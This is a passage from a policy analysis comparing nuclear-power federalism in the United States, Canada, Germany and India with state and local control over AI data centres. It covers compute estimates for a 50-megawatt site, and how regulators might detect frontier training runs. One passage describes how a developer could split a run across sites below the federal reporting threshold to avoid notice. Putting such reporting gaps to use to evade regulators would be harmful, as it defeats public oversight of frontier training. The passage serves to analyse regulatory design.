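Provinces would also resist a declaration covering data centres, because it would take away provincial control of sites that Alberta is competing to attract and British Columbia is rationing power to. The Attorney General of Saskatchewan has argued that courts should interpret the declaratory power narrowly, in a Supreme Court of Canada case about labour relations at grain elevators, which Parliament has also declared to be federal works.

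No published federal proposal appears to use the power in this way. The data-centre principles of September 2026 are voluntary, and the two federal bills of June 2026 do not deal with sites.

### Germany: state officials under federal orders

Nuclear safety is one of the subjects on which the German Länder must follow federal instructions. Article 87c of the Basic Law allows the Länder to license and inspect nuclear plants on the federation's behalf. Under Article 85, a federal minister can tell a Land ministry how to decide a particular case, even if the Land's own choice would be lawful.

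The leading dispute concerned a reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Construction began in 1973, but the Land's government later turned against the project, and after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 it wanted to re-examine the reactor's safety. In 1988 the federal environment minister gave the Land a binding instruction on how to carry out that assessment. North Rhine-Westphalia challenged the instruction in the Federal Constitutional Court.

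The Land lost in May 1990. The judges ruled that the federation may take over the decision about what a permit should contain whenever it chooses, but that dealing with the operator and issuing the permit always remain with the Land. A Land cannot refuse an instruction because it thinks it is wrong, or even unlawful. It can object if the instruction is unclear or if the federation gave it no chance to comment. The judges also made an exception for an instruction so dangerous to the public that nobody could responsibly carry it out.

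The Kalkar reactor never produced electricity. In March 1991 the federal research minister announced the end of the project, which had cost about seven billion marks, and blamed North Rhine-Westphalia. The federal government could legally settle each disputed point, but licensing a reactor takes hundreds of decisions, and the Land's officials still had to prepare them. A right to give instructions is much more effective for stopping a project than for forcing a reluctant administration to finish one.

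Federal control later worked against Länder that favoured nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 under a federal law. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, wanted his Land to keep one of them running, but the federal parliament would have had to change the law.

The Bundestag could not apply this system to data centres without a constitutional amendment, which requires two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Article 85 covers only subjects the constitution specifies, and neither AI nor building permits are among them. An amendment would let the federation tell a Land office how to decide on a data centre, but the EU would still supervise the models trained there.

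### India: national reactors on state land

India's constitution puts atomic energy on the Union List (entry 6), so states cannot pass their own nuclear safety laws. The national government chooses sites for nuclear plants but normally relies on the states, which control land, to acquire each site, resettle the people living there and police any protests.

West Bengal used this dependence to stop a nuclear plant at Haripur, on the coast. Farmers and fishing families began protesting the plan in 2006, and in 2007 police killed 14 people in the same district during a conflict over land for a chemical hub. In 2009 the national government approved the site in principle for six large Russian reactors. Mamata Banerjee became chief minister in May 2011 after campaigning against forced land acquisition. That August her government announced it would not allow the plant, and the national government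 did not build it.

The national government had the legal means to go ahead. Acquiring property is a concurrent power. In December 1962, in a case West Bengal brought over coal-bearing land, India's Supreme Court ruled that Parliament may authorise the compulsory purchase even of land a state owns. But national officials would have had to remove thousands of people from their homes without help from the state's police or land officers.

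The opposite happened at Kudankulam, in Tamil Nadu. The state government asked for a halt in 2011, when two reactors were nearly finished and protesters were blocking the site. It reversed its position in March 2012 and sent police to end the blockade, and the first reactor began supplying power the next year. The national government had the same legal authority at both sites, so the main differences were how much it had already built and whether the state was willing to help.

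In December 2025, India's Parliament replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 with the SHANTI Act, which lets private Indian companies build and run nuclear plants. Previously, only the national government's own bodies and companies could do so. An operator needs a licence from the national government and a separate safety authorisation from the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, which now has a statutory basis. States still have no say over safety, but they keep their authority over land. A private nuclear company will therefore have to negotiate with a state for its site, much as Google did at Visakhapatnam, and may be able to choose between several states.

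### What the nuclear cases suggest for data centres

A state pause on data centres over electricity bills, as in New York, closely resembles California's halt on reactors. Both stop construction for reasons that states have always been allowed to consider, and both leave others to regulate the technology's special dangers. If Congress passed a safety law for frontier AI modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, states could probably still pause data centres because of cost.

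A state pause openly based on the danger of AI would be less secure, and whether it survived would depend on what Congress regulated. If a federal agency licensed models but not data centres, building a data centre would be like mining uranium, an earlier step that Congress had left to the states. The state's motive would then probably not matter, on the reasoning of six justices in *Virginia Uranium*. If Congress also required licences for large training sites, those sites would be more like reactors. A state could still refuse them because of their cost under *Pacific Gas*, but not because it considered the federal safety rules too weak.

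There is no federal frontier-AI statute yet, so the federal government has no field to occupy. If a statute included an express preemption clause, as several AI bills have, judges would start with the clause's wording.

When a company applies for a reactor licence, nuclear law also requires the NRC to notify the state concerned and let its representatives offer evidence and question witnesses. The state can therefore raise safety concerns with the federal regulator but cannot veto the licence. A federal AI regulator could usefully give the same right to a state that hosts a training site, which would then have less reason to disguise a safety concern as a complaint about noise.

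### Where the comparison fails

A reactor is most dangerous to the people near it, so California avoided most of the risk from new plants by refusing to allow them. New York can refuse a data centre, but the developer can train the same model in Texas and offer it to New Yorkers as soon as it is finished. Refusing the data centre spares residents its noise and demand for power but gives them almost no protection from the model.

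Nuclear accidents can cause harm across borders. Congress stated in the U.S. Code that reactors may cause "interstate damage" as one reason for regulating them nationally. Fallout from Chernobyl led the British government to restrict sheep farming in parts of Wales until 2012. But radiation exposure generally falls with distance, and emergency planners know where every reactor is. In contrast, the harm an AI model can do does not depend on how far its users live from the computers that trained it.

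An objection that failed in *Pacific Gas* would be much stronger for AI. The utilities argued that if California had been worried about costs, it would also have forbidden them to build nuclear plants in other states. The U.S. Supreme Court called this hypothetical because it saw no sign that the utilities planned to build elsewhere. Frontier AI developers already choose between states and countries. At the time of the case, a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, so a one-year pause would have made little difference. The largest AI sites are growing so quickly that the same delay would give a developer good reason to move.

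A trained model is more like nuclear material than like a reactor, because someone can steal it and use it elsewhere. American law treats that danger as national too. Even where a state has taken over regulating some nuclear materials, the NRC keeps its power to guard against the loss or diversion of material that could be used in a weapon. A similar rule for AI would make developers protect their finished models wherever they store them. It would be harder to enforce because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so inspectors could not detect the theft by checking for missing material, as they can by weighing uranium.

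## Whether control of energy and land helps or blocks safety rules

State, provincial and local control of electricity and land has so far had little effect on safety rules for frontier AI. Optimists think grid companies and permit offices could help a national regulator, because they learn of large sites early and can attach conditions or delay construction. Pessimists worry that local authorities could refuse sites a national programme needs, or attract developers with lax terms. Sceptics reply that permits apply to buildings, not to the models and AI companies that safety rules govern. The evidence mostly supports the sceptics, though local records help locate the largest sites.

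### What a 50-megawatt connection reveals

Suppose a grid operator tells a national regulator that a new data centre has a 50-megawatt connection, the size at which the US federal orders of June 2026 begin to apply. The regulator wants to know whether the site could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. It can estimate how long such a run would take:

training time = operations required ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

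The number of chips depends on how much power each one needs. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated power of 700 watts, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by about 1.4 for cooling and other overheads. That brings each H100 to about 1.7 kilowatts.

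Most new sites use faster chips. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). AIgazine's *xAI data center needs 1GW of power* estimates that about 110,000 GB300 chips, which use the B300, draw around 300 megawatts including all overheads, or 2.7 kilowatts each. The figure is rough, but Epoch AI's multipliers give a similar 2.9 kilowatts for the closely related GB200.

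The table assumes that training uses 40 percent of the chips' capacity at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training.

| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| **Power per chip, with overheads** | 1.7 kW | 2.7 kW |
| **Chips on a 50 MW connection** | About 29,000 | About 18,000 |
| **Operations per second per chip** | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| **Time for 10²⁶ operations** | 99 days | 63 days |
| **Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations** | 495 days | 316 days |

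A 50-megawatt site can therefore cross the legal threshold in two or three months, but it cannot keep up with the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* estimates that the largest run drew over 100 megawatts.

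At the biggest sites, a run can be too short to show up in ordinary electricity records, such as a monthly bill. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. On the same assumptions, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

### What the calculation cannot show

The regulator now knows what the site could do, but not whether anyone is training a frontier model there. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Those shares include the capacity used to answer customers' questions. So a large AI site may well belong to a company that does not train models near the frontier.

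Better data would help identify AI training. Ansari describes software that recognised it with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the software relied partly on measurements from inside the machines, such as chip and memory use, which are available to a cloud company but not to an electricity company. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer that disguises its work, and no published study measures how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

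A developer could also split a run between sites. With GB300 chips, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 175 megawatts to finish in 90 days. Four sites of 44 megawatts could supply that, each below the federal 50-megawatt line. Training across distant sites is technically harder, but Epoch AI mentions it as one way for developers to keep scaling up. Four utilities, perhaps in four states, would then each see only a quarter of the run's power demand, and none would have reason to suspect a frontier run.

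The regulator would do better to ask developers and cloud companies directly, then check their answers against grid records. If a developer declared no large training runs but rented 400 megawatts of new capacity, the regulator would know where to send an inspector. A state that refused to share its files still could not hide such a site, because it would be visible in satellite images. Epoch AI uses free images to spot land clearing and new buildings, and sharper ones to count cooling fans, from which it estimates the site's power.

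### Conditions, delays and power cuts

No state, province, Land or municipality in the four countries is known to have made a building permit or grid connection depend on the safety of the models trained at the site. The closest example is British Columbia's separate share of electricity for AI, which is unrelated to safety.

Proposals for new conditions follow the same pattern. In August 2026 Senator Raphael Warnock visited the site of a planned OpenAI data centre in Georgia and called for a statewide moratorium. He would exempt only projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution, or involve secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Although the site's future tenant was one of the world's leading AI developers, none of the conditions concerned its models.

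One useful permit condition would require the site's operator to tell the national regulator which tenants train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report any change of tenant. County officials would only have to check that the operator had sent the notice, without judging any model. The condition would add little where national law already required this information.

Grid operators have no authority to cut power to a data centre because a model is dangerous. The June orders and Texas law both provide for equipment that can disconnect large sites, but its purpose is to protect the grid. Most data centres also have backup generators, and Alberta's preference for projects with their own power supply may leave the province with even less control in an emergency. Developers also save copies of a half-trained model at regular intervals, so a training run that loses power can resume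 later or somewhere else.

Local delay is not very dependable either. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes how Hill County, the first Texas county to adopt a data-centre moratorium, rescinded it two weeks later. A developer had sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning power, and dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. In North Carolina, another company is suing Chatham County over a planned 750-megawatt site. The company says it spent more than $11 million on the site after the county confirmed that the zoning rules allowed it. A small county has good reason to fear such a lawsuit, regardless of who is likely to win.

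### Where refused projects go

Developers sometimes move after meeting opposition. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives as its main American example an xAI project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi. The institute points out that people in Memphis still breathe the same air. AI Now campaigns against large data centres, and one case does not show how often developers move. xAI also did not leave Tennessee entirely. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still placed the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, there.

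Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for energy and land. The policy advocate Nat Purser notes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that construction in the region continued, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of that money would have gone there anyway, because those markets were growing. But Singapore used the pause to write stricter rules, and afterwards made companies compete for a small amount of capacity under energy-efficiency standards.

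Economists have studied this kind of movement in other industries. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under stricter federal air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, compared with counties under looser rules. Part of that difference came from growth in the looser counties rather than from factories moving. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI data centres. Alberta's large share of Canada's planned capacity fits this pattern, but cheap gas and an open electricity market could explain it as well as any difference in rules.

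The effect of a single refusal depends on how much capacity the state or province controls. Live data-centre capacity in the United States and Canada totals about 42 gigawatts. The table compares some regional figures with that total.

| | Capacity | Compared with the US and Canadian total |
|---|---|---|
| **Virginia, operating** | 11,275 MW | 27% |
| **All of Canada, operating** | 1,400 MW | 3% |
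| **Alberta, first phase of new connections** | 1,200 MW | 3% |
| **New York–New Jersey market, operating** | 657 MW | 1.6% |
| **British Columbia, two-year allocation** | 400 MW | 1% |

Only the rough proportions matter, and even they overstate the effect of a moratorium on new permits, because existing sites would keep running. Virginia could slow the whole industry by refusing new sites, but New York or British Columbia could barely affect it.

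Frontier computing is more concentrated. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers can draw 15.1 gigawatts for their computing equipment. The largest site accounts for about 7 percent of that, and a state had to allow it. Refusing one such project could set its developer back considerably, even if rivals kept building elsewhere.

Relocation also becomes harder if many places refuse at once. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, according to Krueger's *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on data-centre construction. Texas has been an obvious destination for projects that other states turn away, so a pause there would matter much more than New York's. Hinojosa probably could not impose a general ban without the state legislature.

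AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* concludes that wider moratoria work better than local ones, because local ones can push projects into neighbouring areas with weaker protections. For AI safety, even a national moratorium may be too narrow. If every American state refused new sites, developers could still build in Canada, India or the Gulf, subject to US controls on chip exports.

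### Whether states can obstruct a national safety rule

A state cannot exempt a developer from national law by offering it land. If Canada's Parliament made unlicensed frontier training a crime, Alberta could sell a developer cheap electricity, but the developer would still need the licence. The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever the developer trains them, so a company with European customers must comply whether it trains in Texas or Frankfurt. Even California's state law applies to the developer regardless of where its data centre is.

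States therefore compete mainly over taxes, power and environmental rules. None attaches AI safety conditions to a site, so their neighbours have none to undercut. The competition could still weaken national oversight indirectly, because a state that depends on data-centre investment has a reason to lobby against a strict national law, and its members of Congress can vote against it.

A local government that refused sites would obstruct a national regulator only if the regulator's plans depended on particular buildings. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a testing office doesn't need a gigawatt campus. But if a national government allowed frontier training only at a few heavily guarded sites, a county that refused one of them could delay the whole programme, unless the national government used its own land or overrode the county.

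The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has outlined a possible "obstruction doctrine" for such conflicts in the United States. Part of it would bar states from interfering with national initiatives, such as large infrastructure projects. The outline relies on older Supreme Court cases about transport. In 1981, for example, the Court struck down an Iowa limit on truck length that interfered with interstate highway traffic. No single source endorses the doctrine, according to the outline.

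Those cases are weak support for overriding a county's refusal of a data centre. Iowa's rule stopped trucks travelling to other states, whereas a county that refuses a data centre does not stop anyone from sending data through the county. Judges are also unlikely to create a broad new limit on state law after *Ross*, the pork case.

#### Fragmentation in the United States and China

In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu raises a different worry about divided control, arguing that the United States and China are both moving towards fragmented AI governance. American states take the lead while the federal government plays a limited role. China is more centralised, but its local governments carry out national AI policy and experiment with policies of their own.

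Wu attributes the similarity to the technology industry, which increasingly acts as a regulator alongside central and local governments. Companies supply the technology and control access to it, and they often use local protectionism and differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests. On this account, a developer gains bargaining power because several governments want its investment, even if no state repeals a safety rule.

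Wu's account describes the contest for data centres well. A rival state complained about the size of the incentives for Google's project in Andhra Pradesh, and xAI could move a project from Tennessee to Mississippi. The account fits safety rules less well, because a developer cannot escape a national rule by moving within the country. The picture of a passive federal government is also out of date. In 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw a model and barred the company from military systems, without consulting any state.

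The comparison with China also has limits. Wu quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who describes Chinese policy as local experiments that the national leadership may choose to spread. Unlike Quebec, a Chinese province has no constitutional powers that it can defend in court against the national government. In 2022, for instance, China's government chose Inner Mongolia as one of its national computing hubs. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Huawei has since built there has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China is well behind in computing power, but its provinces' control of land is unlikely to be the reason.

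### A building ban as safety policy

The clearest attempt to connect data-centre construction with AI safety comes from the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, calling it a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

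The bill, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack. The ban would end only when Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it:

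- The federal government must review and approve AI products before companies release them.
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI, and policies must prevent job losses.
- New data centres must not raise electricity bills or harm the environment.
- Affected communities must have the power to approve or reject each data centre.
- Data centres must create union jobs and receive no government subsidies.

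Only the approval requirement deals directly with dangerous models. It applies to products before their release, so a developer could train a model and use it internally without approval. The bill would also require the Energy Secretary to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water, power, emissions, noise and wages, with powers to inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Although the bill is presented as a safety measure, it would mostly collect the same information as a county planning office, and the reports would not have to list the models each site trains.

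The bill would affect other federations by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Those laws would have to include the ban on subsidies and the local right of refusal. India's national tax holiday and Andhra Pradesh's incentives for Google would conflict with the subsidy ban, so India might lose access to American chips unless it changed its policies. Purser objects that such terms would use America's influence over the chip supply for domestic priorities, many of them unrelated to safety.

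#### Whether delay buys time

Brookings argues that moratoria are no substitute for oversight and that governments need to hold the companies accountable. The usual reply is that a pause gives governments time to work out how. Sanders made this case for the bill, saying Congress is far behind in understanding AI. The bill also addresses Brookings's objection, since the pause could not end until Congress had created a system for approving AI products.

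That answer is weaker than it looks, because Congress could repeal the moratorium without passing any safety law, and the bill gives no agency money or staff to develop tests in the meantime. The bill's many conditions are also harder to satisfy together, so a disagreement about union contracts could hold up an agreement on model testing. Purser calls the approach a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit computing power and thereby slow AI. Purser would rather give a national safety institute the power to require evaluations.

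It is also uncertain how long a moratorium would delay frontier AI. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay published before the bill's text, argues that a full year's freeze might cause a delay of only a few months, because existing data centres would keep running and developers would put their money into research or into power supplies for when construction resumed. The bill is somewhat stricter than the essay assumed because it also forbids upgrades. Replacing H100s with GB300s lets a 50-megawatt site do over 50 percent more computing, so blocking that upgrade would slow a developer further. The effect would still build up gradually, since a freeze stops growth but leaves existing chips in use.

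Critics disagree about how much harm the lost growth would do. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier argue that limiting computing power does not give safety work more time and only lets politicians ration progress. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Tageblatt's *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (2026), observes that mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly and can so far use only modest abilities. If Rajan is right, a short pause in building would do little harm to most businesses and much more to the developers racing to build the next model.

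Krueger, an AI researcher who wants an indefinite international pause, says a data-centre moratorium isn't enough. A paper Krueger wrote with 26 researchers proposes replacing training chips with ones that can only run approved models. This would move control from county boards to the national governments that oversee the chip trade, but it would take time. Ansari reports an estimate that other controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

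*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than America's lead over China would allow. On that view, a one-year halt to construction in New York, or even the whole United States, would help only if it led to something much larger.

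In March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber, but on 17 November leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley had urged colleagues to act on one before their party lost its majority. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with a bill to regulate the technology directly by banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development.

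A Congress willing to stop all data-centre construction could also pass a law on AI training, which would cover existing sites without restricting ordinary cloud computing. The best argument for including construction is that a ban on it is easier to verify, because inspectors can see building work but need a company's records to know what its computers have been running.
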